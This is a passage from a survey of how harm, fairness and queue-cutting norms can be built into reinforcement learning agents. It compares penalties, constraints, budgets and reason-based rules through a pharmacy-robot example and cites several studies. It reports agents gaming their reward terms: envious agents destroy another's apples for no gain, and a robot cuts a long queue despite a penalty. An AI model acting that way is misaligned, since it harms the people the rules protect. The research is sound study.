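Richens and colleagues accept that a designer must choose the default, and compare this to choosing the control group in a drug trial. Beckers and colleagues regard disagreement about the default as a strength, because their definition shows exactly what people disagree about. The view also keeps part of its advantage over a list, because the designer specifies one pattern of good conduct instead of every way of departing from it. If the default is what an ordinary considerate customer would do, rolling over someone's foot, blocking the entrance and reading out a stranger's prescription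 all count as harm, provided the robot can estimate how much people mind them.

### Levelling down

Terms that reward equality can reward an agent for making better-off people worse off, since that reduces inequality just as helping worse-off people does. Philosophers call this levelling down, and object that it can make some people worse off and nobody better off.

Hughes and colleagues observed this in trained agents. They put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer apples could press a button that destroyed all the other's uncollected apples, but it gained no apples by doing so. Envious agents pressed the button, while ordinary agents never did. The formula gives an envious agent a higher score for pressing it. Suppose the agents would collect 10 and 20 apples, with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The poorer agent scores 10 − 5 × 10 = −40 if it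 doesn't press the button, and 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.5 if it destroys all the other's apples. In a pharmacy with two counters, an envious robot in the slower queue would have a reason to block the faster one.

One reply is that equality is only one value among several, so levelling down can improve matters in one respect and still be wrong overall. In a reward function, this means adding an equality term to total welfare, and the outcome then depends on how much weight that term has. Suppose two people have 10 and 4, and a resource worth 2 is useful only to the richer one. Giving it to her raises the total by 2 and the variance from 9 to 16. If the equality term is the negative of the variance, with weight *w*, and the total has weight 1 − *w*, the program throws the resource away whenever *w* is above 2/9, or about 0.22.

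Another reply is to choose a measure that never rewards a loss that benefits no one. Kumar and Yeoh separate measures of spread, such as variance and the Gini index, from social welfare functions, which can favour the worse off and still rise when everyone gains. One such welfare function is the sum of the logarithms of people's payoffs. Giving the resource to the richer person always raises this sum, but giving the same amount to the poorer person raises it more. However, the better off then have little reason to give way. In the four-agent job, an agent never handed over under such measures until Kumar and Yeoh added the correction for what rivals could gain.

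In the pharmacy queue, let each person's payoff be 20 minus the number of steps they have waited since arriving. If everyone takes their turn, the logarithms of the payoffs sum to 18.47. If the robot cuts in with a one-step errand, the sum falls to 18.39, so the logarithmic measure favours waiting. If the errand takes only half a step, cutting in raises the sum to 18.61, so the measure favours cutting in, as total waiting time did.

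A designer could also keep guilt and drop envy. An agent with α = 0 never gains by destroying what others have, since this only increases its lead, which guilt penalizes. With β below 1, it never gains by wasting its own reward either. At β = 0.95, the guilt term would stop the robot from cutting in with either errand. But an agent that is ahead of everyone else would keep only 5% of any further gain, which leaves it little reason to do its task well. It would also have no reason to police anyone else, and in Harvest the envious agents protected the apples because they were willing to give up reward to make others lose some.

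## Can a penalty do the work of a prohibition?

In the 8-step queue, a designer can make the robot wait by deducting more than 6 points for cutting in or by forbidding it to cut in. If every constraint had an equivalent penalty, the first two views would differ only over whether the penalty or the constraint is easier to set. An equivalent penalty usually exists for a ban that allows no violations, but there may be none for a limit that allows a few.

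### A task that no fixed price produces

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an agent that moves between three places. It has to monitor two regions, R₁ and R₂, with R₀ between them. From R₀ it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀. One solution is to toss a fair coin at every step, which gives each place exactly a third of the agent's time.

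To get this behaviour with fixed weights, the designer would give the agent 1 point for each step in R₀, λ₁ points for each step in R₁ and λ₂ points for each step in R₂.

- If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent returns to R₀ every second step. That leaves half its time for two regions that need two-thirds.
- If either is above 1, the agent goes to the region that pays more and stays there for good.
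- If both are exactly 1, every step earns the same, so every policy ties, including those that never visit R₂.

The required policy is among the best only in the last case, and there the reward gives the agent no reason to choose it.

An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that takes the same action whenever it is in the same state. If tossing a coin between two actions is also best, each action must be just as good on its own, so no reward can make the coin toss strictly better. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected winnings, so knowing the opponent's strategy doesn't help a player choose one. Similarly, knowing the ideal Lagrange multiplier isn't enough to determine how the agent should act. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy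 Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) calls the belief that it is enough the "scalarization fallacy".

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to adjust the weights after training. The agent first learns to act well under any combination of weights. Once the agent is deployed, a region's weight rises while the agent is spending too little time there and falls while it is spending too much. This is the usual multiplier update, except that it never stops. In a simulation of the three places, the agent switched between always leaving R₁ and always staying there. Neither policy meets the requirement on its own, but the agent spent an average of a third of its time in R₁. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, provided some policy could meet them all with some margin. In a larger test with four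 regions, all 100 runs met all four requirements.

The changing weight works because it records the agent's shortfall so far. With this record, the agent doesn't need to randomize. It can repeat the cycle R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂ and spend exactly a third of its time in each place. A fixed penalty per step can't require that cycle, because it doesn't depend on what the agent has done before.

### The same problem in two queues

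This problem arises in the earlier pharmacy example, where 8-step and 15-step queues are equally common and the limit is 0.1 cuts per visit. Cutting in gains the robot 6 points in the shorter queue and 13 in the longer one.

| Rule | 8-step queue | 15-step queue | Cuts per visit | Average goal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 6 | cuts in | cuts in | 1 | 18 |
| Penalty between 6 and 13 | waits | cuts in | 0.5 | 15 |
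| Penalty above 13 | waits | waits | 0 | 8.5 |
| Limit of 0.1 cuts per visit | waits | cuts in on 20% of visits | 0.1 | 9.8 |

Under a fixed penalty, the robot either never cuts in or does so at least five times as often as the limit allows. At a penalty of exactly 13, waiting and cutting in score the same in the long queue, so the robot might do either.

Penalties do have this limitation, but it is a poor argument for the constraint. With a penalty of 14, the robot earns 1.3 fewer points per visit than it does with the limit, and nobody loses their place. Most pharmacists would probably prefer the penalty to the limit.

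Behavior that meets the limit exactly is also hard to defend to the people in the queue. If the robot cuts in at random, the customers it passes lose their places by chance. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes a similar point about websites and self-driving cars, where random decisions raise questions of accountability and explanation. Adjusting the multiplier during deployment removes the randomness, but the behavior is still hard to defend, because whether a customer keeps her place depends on what the robot did to other people on earlier visits. With the same updates as in the earlier 8-step example, the robot cuts into a long queue, waits its turn for the next nine visits, and then cuts into the next long queue it meets.

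How often the robot can cut into the long queue also depends on how many short queues there are. If only one visit in ten meets the long queue, the robot can cut in there every time and stay within the limit of 0.1. The lunchtime customers have the same claim as before, but their chance of losing their place has risen from 20% to 100% because the mornings are quieter. Under a constraint on averages, the best policy can depend on how often the agent starts in each state, whereas in an ordinary MDP one policy can be best wherever the agent starts.

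The limit also leads the robot to make its cuts in the longer queue, where each cut delays 13 people instead of 6 (if everyone needs one step at the counter). The designer could set a separate limit of 0.1 for each queue, which lowers the average return from 9.8 to 9.45. She could instead limit the number of people delayed. The robot would then gain 1 point per person delayed in either queue, so it would have no reason to prefer the longer one.

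### The policy at the end of training

Most designers stop adjusting the multiplier when training ends and deploy the latest policy. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is risky. In one experiment, a simulated walker was trained to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked steady when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the agent alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. A designer who stopped such a run at an arbitrary moment could get either behavior. In the pharmacy, she could get a robot that cuts into every long queue or one that cuts into none, and a chart of average violations during training would not show this risk.

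Moskovitz and colleagues damp the swings by changing how each update is calculated. Their update follows twice the current gradient (the direction of fastest improvement) minus the previous gradient, rather than the current gradient alone. Both the policy and the multiplier need this change. They prove that the method settles on one policy in the idealised problem, and report experiments in which it also did so with neural networks. The pharmacy robot would then settle on cutting into a fifth of long queues at random, which is what the designer asked for.

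### When the limit is zero

Moskovitz and colleagues mention an exception. If the limit is close to the lowest or highest value that any policy can reach, one of the rewards dominates and a fixed weighting gives nearly the right policy. A ban is the extreme case of a low limit. In the table above, any penalty over 13 has the same effect as a ban.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a general version for failures that an agent must never reach. With a large enough finite penalty, the best policy avoids failure wherever it still can, and does the task as well as any policy that avoids failure. The result resembles the minimum ethical weight from the first view, and it also covers continuous motion, such as a robot's. It assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. When results can vary by chance, *ROSARL* (2023) derives a penalty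 that minimises the probability of reaching unsafe states, and estimates it during training.

Massiani and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which agents trained with plain penalties met their safety constraints and did better than agents trained with a well-known constrained algorithm. But they warn that a designer often can't compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and that a very large penalty can keep the agent from exploring.

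The earlier problem with the pharmacy robot also remains. Unlike a ban, a penalty requires predicting the largest gain the robot will ever get from cutting the queue, because the penalty has to exceed that gain. A penalty of 14 is enough for the two usual queues, but the robot would still cut into a 25-step one.

### Four training methods in one game

Singh and colleagues, whose Craftax agents killed fewer animals under a penalty of 10, compared that penalty with three other methods in 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three runs per setting:

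- a fixed penalty of 10 per violation, which in some versions also ended the episode after the first or the fourth violation;
- a weighted sum, with the weight on that penalty varied from 0.1 to 10;
- a Lagrange multiplier, with limits from 0.5 to 4 violations per episode on average;
- a per-episode budget, which allowed a set number of violations in each episode.

There were two other dilemmas besides the ban on killing harmless animals. In one, each unit of wood beyond the eighth counted as a violation. In the other, a violation was killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away, before it was a threat. The second dilemma hardly tested anything, because agents without ethical training committed this violation only about 1.4 times in 100,000 steps.

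The per-episode budget is itself a kind of penalty. An episode with game score *R* and *v* violations, under a budget of *k*, is worth

σ(12(*k* + 0.5 − *v*)) · *R* − *v*

where σ is a smooth switch that goes from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as its input goes from positive to negative. Take a budget of one and a game score of 34. With one kill the episode is worth 32.9, and with two it is worth −1.9. The first kill costs about 1 point and the second costs almost everything the agent has earned. At each step the agent receives the change in this value, and it can see its own running totals. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train it, with no multiplier and no separate constraint.

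On average score against average violations, the four methods were indistinguishable. Singh and colleagues had expected this, because a suitable fixed weight can reach any point on that trade-off. The difference lay in how the violations were spread across episodes. These are the results for three agents with similar scores in the animal dilemma, each tested on about 2,400 episodes:

| Method | Average score | Episodes with more than one kill | Kills per episode in the worst 10% |
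|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrange multiplier, average limit 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The last row makes fixed weights look worse than they are. The fixed-weight agent killed nearly twice as often per step as the other two, so it would have had more bad episodes however its kills were spread across episodes. Comparing the budget with the multiplier is fairer because their kill rates were almost equal. The gap between them, roughly 10 bad episodes versus roughly 31, is real but small.

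The difference was much larger in the wood dilemma. At an average score of about 34.5, 10% of episodes had more than one violation with the budget, compared with 55% with the multiplier. But one of the training runs in that dilemma collapsed. The small penalty for violations within the budget was also nearly as large as the gain from a violation, so agents had little reason to use the budget.

Singh and colleagues checked whether the budget agent did better only because it could observe its running totals. They gave the same totals to an agent trained on a weighted sum, and its worst episodes were about as bad as those of an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a similar score. In Sootla and colleagues' pendulum test, an agent that couldn't observe its budget did badly. An agent therefore seems to need both the running total and a reward that depends on it.

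Every method lost 5 to 6 points under strict compliance, about 16% of the score. Agents with a budget of one kill per episode lost 2.9 points and agents with the matching multiplier lost 2.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Agents allowed two or four kills scored no better than agents allowed one.

The simple penalty enforced an outright ban almost as well as a per-episode budget of zero. Agents killed in about 1% of episodes under the penalty of 10 and in almost none under the zero budget, but the zero-budget agents scored about a point less. This fits the theory that a penalty can enforce a ban if it is much larger than what the agent gains from a violation.

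The study has limits beyond its single game and few runs. Discounting distorts the budget agent's reward by up to 3 or 4 points, and the distance rule counts a shot at a distant archer as unprovoked. Singh and colleagues leave a comparison with a hard budget like Sauté RL's to future work. They limit their claim to violations that don't cancel out across episodes, and accept that an average is the right target for quantities such as power use or bandwidth.

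### Unequal work in a simulated hospital

Fairness between agents raises a different difficulty, because inequality belongs to the whole team and no single act causes it. Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, trained three agents to resuscitate a patient in a simulated hospital. The agents had to fetch a board, place it under the patient, give chest compressions, fetch a breathing mask and give rescue breaths, in that order. The measure of fairness was Jain's index. If *w_i* is the number of tasks that agent *i* completes and there are *n* agents, the index is

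(Σ *w_i*)² / (*n* Σ *w_i*²)

With three agents, the index is 1 if they share the work equally and 0.33 if one of them does everything. Some agents trained with a fixed penalty on inequality, and others with a multiplier that rose until the index reached a target.

| Training | Final penalty weight | Fairness of workload | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0.33 | 83% |
| Fixed penalty | 10 | 0.43 | 87% |
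| Fixed penalty | 30 | 0.47 | 90% |
| Target 0.55 | 3.6 | 0.60 | 93% |
| Target 0.65 | 5.6 | 0.64 | 90% |
| Target 0.75 | 7.4 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Target 0.85 | 20 | 0.93 | 86% |

Ekpo and colleagues suggest that agents under a fixed penalty can settle into specialised roles and go on "absorbing the static penalty". This is plausible because a team that finishes faster with one agent doing most of the work may gain more from the speed than it loses to a constant penalty for inequality. The pharmacy robot makes the same trade when it accepts a 10-point penalty to cut into the 15-step queue.

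However, much of the difference between the fixed and adaptive penalties must come from something other than their size. In three of the four adaptive setups, the weight ended below the smaller fixed penalty, yet the agents shared the work more equally. In the fourth, the weight reached its cap of 20 in every run, so it ended as a fixed penalty between the two that had failed. The adaptive weight starts at zero, which may let agents learn the task before fairness matters. Alternatively, the two kinds of penalty may be on different scales, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

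Ekpo and colleagues also report that at least 99% of episodes met the target in every adaptive setting. That can't be right for the target of 0.75, because the average fairness would then have to be at least 0.74, and it was 0.67. The adaptive method had better averages than fixed penalties, but with five runs per setting, the improvement was statistically significant only for the targets of 0.65 and 0.85.

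### Should constraints be the default?

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that anyone with a non-negotiable requirement should start from a constraint. The paper is about deep learning in general, but its three arguments also apply to agents.

They first illustrate the mismatch described above with the task of making cos *x* as small as possible, for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* below a limit. If the penalty weight on sin *x* is under 1, the solution exceeds the limit, but at any weight over 1 it jumps to the opposite end of the range and gives up all the performance the limit would have allowed. The robot's behaviour changes in the same abrupt way when the penalty passes 13.

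They next argue that finding a penalty weight is laborious. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used a Lagrange multiplier instead, with the same 20 values as step sizes, 15 hit the target. The multiplier reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good weight. In another task, searching for a weight took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needs one. A single run with a multiplier took about 2% to 5% longer than a run with a fixed penalty.

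An inspector can check the claim "at most one cut in ten visits," and anyone who relaxes it has to change the number in public. A penalty of 10 doesn't commit the robot to any particular conduct. An engineer could lower it to 5 and call the change routine tuning, and nobody outside the team would know that the robot now cuts into short queues as well.

Ramirez and colleagues grant five points to the other side:

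- A penalty suits something the designer only wants to discourage, where a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable would be artificial.
- Penalties are simpler to build.
- They are often good enough.
- Constrained problems can be hard to solve. The multiplier may swing or diverge, and the usual cure adds settings that need tuning. In the cosine example, the plain multiplier method never converges without it.
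- A system that meets a constraint in training may break it in use.

Their reply to the last point is that penalties have the same weakness, which is true but doesn't make the constraint any safer. Suppose the pharmacy robot learns to cut into 20% of long queues, and the shop then gets busier, so that the robot meets a long queue on four visits in five. It now cuts in on 16% of visits, though it is still certified at 10%. A penalty above 13 would still have worked after the change, because that threshold depends on how long the queues are, not on how often each length occurs. Adjusting the multiplier during deployment would also bring the rate back down, but only if the detector works outside the training environment.

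### Matching the method to the norm

Ramirez and colleagues advise using penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements. This distinction is too coarse for norms of conduct, where it matters whether good behaviour on one occasion can make up for bad behaviour on another.

A penalty can replace a prohibition for some norms. If a delivery robot makes noise in a corridor or takes up space in a lift, people mind the total disturbance, and a quiet day partly makes up for a loud one. A limit on the average fits these norms, and a Lagrange multiplier is a good way to enforce it. The designer should measure the amount of disturbance instead of counting incidents, because a robot limited only by the number of incidents will cause them when they disturb the most people.

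When a robot wrongs a particular person, its good conduct elsewhere does not compensate that person. A customer who loses her place gains nothing from the nine visits on which the robot behaved well. Norms against such wrongs need a limit that applies within each episode, usually zero, because a limit of one per errand would let the robot wrong someone on every errand.

If the limit is zero violations, a fixed penalty can enforce it, but only if the designer knows the most a violation could ever gain the robot and is willing to let it commit violations while it learns. Both conditions held in Craftax, where a kill was worth about 2.5 points and the animals were simulated. In a shop where the queue might double, a method that doesn't weigh the violation against the gain is safer, such as one that ranks avoiding violations above return. If even the first violation is unacceptable, as with injuring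 someone, the designer has to block the action before the robot takes it.

Fixed penalties work best for minor courtesies, such as not standing too close or not making the pharmacist repeat herself. An occasional lapse does little harm, there are too many legitimate exceptions to list, and a robot that weighs the lapse against its errand will usually choose sensibly.

Cutting in line wrongs particular people, but it is sometimes justified, as when a customer is having a severe allergic reaction. A designer who relies only on the size of the penalty has to set it low enough that the agent will cut in during an emergency and high enough that it won't cut into an ordinary lunchtime queue. She can avoid that conflict by designing the violation detector to exempt emergencies. She can then make the penalty for every other cut as high as she likes, provided she can define an emergency in terms the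 detector can check.

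## Can the rule against cutting in line be written down?

A designer has to define cutting in for the detector before she can exempt emergencies. Penalties, multipliers, budgets and supervisors all depend on that definition. The obvious candidate is first come, first served, under which the robot cuts in whenever it goes ahead of someone who arrived earlier.

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) describes ordinary cases in which whether someone may skip the line depends on what they want. A deli customer who has bought soup and dropped his spoon can probably ask for another without queueing again. A customer who wants a glass of tap water can usually go straight to the counter. A customer who wants to buy a soda probably can't, even if the soda delays the queue no longer than the water. A detector that applied first come, first served would report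 all three, including the two that are probably acceptable.

### Twenty-five reasons for skipping a queue

Awad and colleagues recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about one setting: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom queue (7) or airport security (6). They answered yes or no to whether the person in each scenario could skip the queue.

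Participants also rated how much better or worse off the cut would leave the first, middle and last person in the queue, the whole queue together, and the person cutting in. They judged what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in, and how likely the situation was on any given day. Half the participants gave their ratings first and half gave their verdicts first, but the order made no detectable difference.

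The researchers also noted whether the person wanted the "main service", meaning a purchase at the deli, the toilet in the bathroom or screening at the airport. These are some of the results:

| Who wants to skip the queue | Wants the main service | Said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar | yes | 89% |
| Technician who has come to repair the deli's oven | no | 88% |
| Someone about to vomit in the bathroom queue | yes | 86% |
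| Customer who dropped a spoon | no | 85% |
| Passenger whose flight leaves in 20 minutes | yes | 59% |
| Customer who wants tap water | no | 56% |
| Someone who only needs to wash their hands | no | 46% |
| Customer who has fasted for 24 hours | yes | 31% |
| Customer with questions about next week's catering | no | 31% |
| Customer who wants another soda | yes | 31% |
| Customer who wants a sandwich | yes | 21% |
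| Passenger whose flight leaves in three hours | yes | 19% |

The percentages are calculated from averages in the paper's appendix, which evidently count a "no" as 1. The group sizes behind those averages add up to 400, so they seem to include people who failed the attention check, which may have raised some of the low figures. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) reports only 4 yes answers out of 86 for the flight in three hours.

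No simple rule reproduces these answers. A ban on cutting in fails for the spoon and the diabetic customer. A more promising rule allows people to skip the queue unless they want the main service. This distinguishes the tap water from the soda, but the diabetic customer would have to wait and the customer with questions about catering could skip. The rule agrees with the majority in only 13 of the 25 scenarios, while letting everybody skip the queue would agree in 15.

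Awad and colleagues also argue that a simple rule would have produced nearly unanimous answers. That argument is weaker, because people following different simple rules would also give divided answers.

All the ratings of harm to other people correlated with the verdicts, and the question about everyone doing the same correlated most strongly. Answers about the airport also differed from those about the deli and the bathroom. The benefit to the person cutting in had no reliable effect, and Awad and colleagues conclude that participants generally considered only the harm to others.

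That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the fact that 89% of participants would let the diabetic customer through, compared with 31% for the hungry one. Among participants who read the same scenario, the statistical test shows that those who thought the diabetic customer would benefit more were no more likely to let her through. It doesn't rule out that differences in need between scenarios affect people's answers.

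### What if everyone did it?

Asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same is called universalization. It can separate two acts that have similar effects when only one person does them. Suppose a pharmacy customer has six steps of other people's business ahead of her, and new customers arrive one step apart. A share *q* of the newcomers may go first, and each of those takes *t* steps. Her wait *W* is the original six steps plus the time taken by everyone who goes ahead of her while she waits:

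*W* = 6 + *qtW*, so *W* = 6 / (1 − *qt*)

If one newcomer in fifty cuts in with a half-step problem like the dropped spoon, she waits 6.06 steps. If being in a hurry is reason enough to cut in, half the newcomers are in a hurry, and each takes one step, she waits 12 steps. A single person cutting in would have delayed her by half a step in the first case and one step in the second.

*When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people reason this way without being prompted. The 49 participants watched eight video game characters line up for water. In each of 39 maps, one character left the line and headed straight for the water, and participants rated how acceptable that was. The researchers also simulated what would happen if every character did the same. Each simulated character took the shortest path to the water, treated the others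 as obstacles and replanned at every step. In some maps everyone got water sooner, and in others the characters blocked one another.

One map resembles the case where counting the effects on others failed to rule out cutting in. The character who left the line raised the group's total welfare, made finishing times more equal and did only slight harm, yet participants judged this wrong. The simulation accounts for this judgment because everyone would have been worse off if they had all left the line.

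Across the maps, five measures together predicted the average judgements with a correlation of 0.89. They were the simulated result of everyone leaving the line, total welfare, places lost, time lost and inequality. Leaving out the simulation reduced the correlation to 0.84. Places lost helped predict the judgements separately from time lost, which suggests that people object to losing their turn as well as to waiting.

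Five overlapping measures are a lot for 39 maps, and some of the details look unreliable. Kwon and colleagues write that all five were significant, but their table shows that time lost was not. The table also shows that greater inequality made leaving the line *more* acceptable.

In separate analyses of each participant, universalization helped to predict the answers of 64%, places lost 59% and total welfare 51%. Every participant allowed some departures from the line, but they didn't all do so on the same basis. All but one of those who judged the acts had grown up in the United States. *How universal is universalization?*, a study across several countries, notes that earlier evidence came only from English-speaking US residents. A pharmacy in another country might therefore need a different detector.

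### From survey answers to a detector

Awad and colleagues wrote their findings down as a three-layer network called a SEP-net (for scenarios, evaluation and preferences). The first layer records the facts, such as the place and the reason for cutting in. The second estimates the consequences, including what would happen if everyone did the same. The third gives the verdict. A direct link from the first layer to the third represents a quick judgement by rule, such as "never at airport security", while the route through the second layer represents deliberation.

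The journal version, *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024), reports that the network predicted participants' answers better than most standard machine-learning methods. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) leave out "most" in their short summary of the paper.

Even if the detector could predict the survey answers perfectly, the designer would still have to decide what it should report. About 44% of participants objected to skipping the queue for tap water. If she multiplied a full penalty of 20 by the share of people who object, the robot would lose 8.9 points for such a cut. It would then skip the 15-step queue, where cutting gains it 13 points, but not the 8-step queue, where cutting gains it 6. A cut-off, such as reporting a violation whenever at least a third of people object, would keep the penalty from shrinking with the share who object. The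 designer could then set the penalty separately, but she would have to choose the cut-off herself.

A language model could replace the network and judge cases nobody had listed. Jin and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 148 short cases about breaking a rule. Of these, 66 were about cutting in line, and the rest were about damaging a neighbour's property or breaking a made-up ban on cannonballing into a pool. For each case, the model predicted whether most people would allow the exception. Their method, MoralCoT, had InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, reason through a series of questions before answering. The questions drew on research into how people decide which exceptions they could all agree to. They report that MoralCoT beat the best existing model by 6.2% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

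That result is mainly of historical interest, since InstructGPT is several generations behind current models. Repeating the test on the same cases would also be less informative, because Jin and colleagues published them and newer models may have seen them in training. Scoring each case by the majority view also hides how much people disagree. A model that answers no gets full marks whether 32% of people would allow the case or only 5% would.

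### What the detector has to remember

In an orderly line, people stand in the order they arrived, so a detector can detect when the robot steps past someone. In a pharmacy where people sit while they wait, their positions don't show who came first. Suppose the robot is at the counter and a woman is sitting by the window. If the robot arrived first, it has done nothing wrong, but if she did, it has cut in line. The scene looks the same either way, so a reward based only on the current scene must treat both cases alike.

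In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, who designed the considerate agents described earlier, argue that fairness is inherently non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the history of a process and not just its present state. They add that it often has to be assessed while the process is still going on. Agents that share one job may only need to have had equal turns by the end of the day, but a queue has to be fair each time someone is served.

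Adding a memory to the state restores the Markov property, because the present state then contains whatever matters about the past. Quixote's place in its story tree and the remaining budget in Sauté RL do the same job. How much the robot must remember depends on what the detector should catch. Suppose six people are waiting when the robot arrives:

- If everyone is served in order and nobody leaves, a counter is enough. It starts at 6 and falls by one each time someone is served, and the robot may go when it reaches 0. That takes 7 possible values.
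- If later arrivals sometimes get served first, the counter falls when it shouldn't. The robot then has to remember which of the six are still waiting, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations.
- To judge whether any of the seven has cut in front of any other, the detector needs the full order of arrival, and there are 5,040 possible orders.

Giving the agent memory multiplies the number of states it has to learn about. FairQCM, an algorithm by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, generates additional training data automatically, so the agent needs less experience of its own.

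Exceptions require more memory. In 6 of Awad and colleagues' 25 scenarios, the person has already waited once, as with the dropped spoon. A detector that deletes its record of customers as soon as they have been served can't distinguish the man who needs a new spoon from someone who has just walked in. A ticket machine solves part of the problem by printing each person's place in line, but the tickets don't show who has already been served a meal, who is unwell, or who has let someone else go first.

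### Reasons and sums

Even a good detector passes only its result to the reward, and one criticism from philosophy is that this loses important information about the reasons behind the result. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, start from the idea of a reason, a fact that counts for or against an act. A verdict such as "you ought to save the child" depends on all the reasons together. In their example, a person can either save a drowning child or keep a dinner appointment with a friend. The promise to the friend is outweighed but still counts, which is why the person should apologise afterwards. Similarly, a robot that cuts in line for a patient with an allergic reaction still has a reason to apologise to the people it passed.

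Knoks and Slavkovik see two problems with treating rewards as reasons. An act usually has several reasons for and against it, but an ordinary reward function gives it only one number. Reasons also differ in kind, so adding them up may not make sense. A designer can lessen the first problem by using a separate reward function for each value, and they credit the 2026 work by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues with doing this. But that method ranks the values in a fixed order, whereas the importance of a promise relative to someone's welfare can change with the situation.

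They object more strongly to a Pac-Man agent by Noothigattu and colleagues, which learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. The rewards it learned mix points for playing well with penalties for eating ghosts, so there is no separate moral standard for judging its behaviour.

Defenders of rewards could reply that a reward function can reproduce the behaviour of any agent that always picks the same act in the same state. If the designer gives 1 point whenever the robot does what the reasons recommend and 0 otherwise, the best policy is to follow the reasons. She can also let a value's weight depend on the state. The criticism is therefore about what the designer has to work out first and whether the agent can explain itself afterwards, rather than what the agent can be trained to do. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that "it maximized the reward" is not an informative justification.

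*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, from December 2025, criticises both rules and rewards from the standpoint of virtue ethics, which judges character more than single acts. It argues that rules enforced as constraints work badly when situations are ambiguous or change, and that a single reward hides trade-offs. It proposes judging agents by dispositions that persist when incentives or circumstances change. This suggests a useful test for the pharmacy robot: lengthen the queue and see whether it still waits. It fails under a penalty of 10. But someone still has to decide what a considerate robot would do about the tap water.

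### An agent that acts on reasons

Dargasz built an agent of this kind. It has a "reason theory", which consists of default rules linking facts to obligations and a priority order for when obligations conflict. In her bridge world, the fact that someone is in the water gives the robot an obligation to rescue them. The fact that someone is on the bridge gives it an obligation not to push them off. If it can't meet both, the priority order decides. A pharmacy version might contain two rules:

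- If someone who arrived earlier is still waiting, don't go before them.
- If the patient is having a severe allergic reaction, get the medicine at once.

The second would take priority. After the agent determines its obligations, separate modules carry them out. A shield can enforce a prohibition, and a trained network can handle a task such as a rescue. When no obligation applies, the robot continues its delivery.

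Neufeld and colleagues' normative supervisor also applies rules that have exceptions, but its designers write the rules in advance. Dargasz's agent learns them from a "moral judge", such as a group of people affected by the system. If the agent ignores someone in the water, the judge tells it that the person's presence was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds a rule. The agent learns more from this feedback than from a penalty, which would indicate only that something was wrong.

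The agent with a fixed ranking of duties sometimes pushed people off the bridge on its way to a rescue, while the multi-objective agent, trained on a weighted sum, waited for the bridge to clear. The first agent's rule depends only on whether someone is in the water, not on how long they can stay afloat, so the agent can't tell when there is time to wait. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a possible weakness of the approach.

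The same feature has advantages. A slightly higher chance of drowning doesn't change the reason-based agent's priorities, though it could change what an agent that adds up rewards chooses. The rules also don't mention the bridge's position. After a change of layout like the one that misled the multi-objective agent, a reason-based agent might have to relearn its route, but its duties would stay the same.

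### Who supplies the reasons?

Even when an agent uses reasons instead of weights, someone still has to specify what matters. In Dargasz's prototype, the moral judge was a program that followed rules. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn a set of reasons from feedback, but a person had already written down the correct answers.

Setting priorities among reasons adds to the work. Ten reasons form 45 pairs that can conflict, and a fixed ranking settles all of these conflicts at once. But Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to fixed rankings of values applies equally to fixed rankings of reasons. If priorities depend on the situation, the judge has to say which features of the situation change them, and the agent needs many more corrections. A designer who uses weights has the same problem if the weights vary with the state.

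The agent also has to tell whether the conditions in its rules are met. "The patient is having a severe allergic reaction" is easy to write but hard for a robot to check. Even "arrived earlier" requires memory, and an exception for harmless line-cutting requires the robot to predict the effects of cutting. As with the choice of baseline for harm, a simple-looking term can require a difficult judgement.

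A designer can still combine reasons with rewards by using the reasons to decide what the detector reports, then training the robot with a penalty or constraint. The pharmacist could then read the list, question an exception and correct it without recalculating a weight. But feedback from more people won't settle cases like the tap water, on which people split 56 to 44. The pharmacist has to choose a rule for her own shop, as she already does for human customers when she puts up a sign.

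## How agents get round fairness and harm terms

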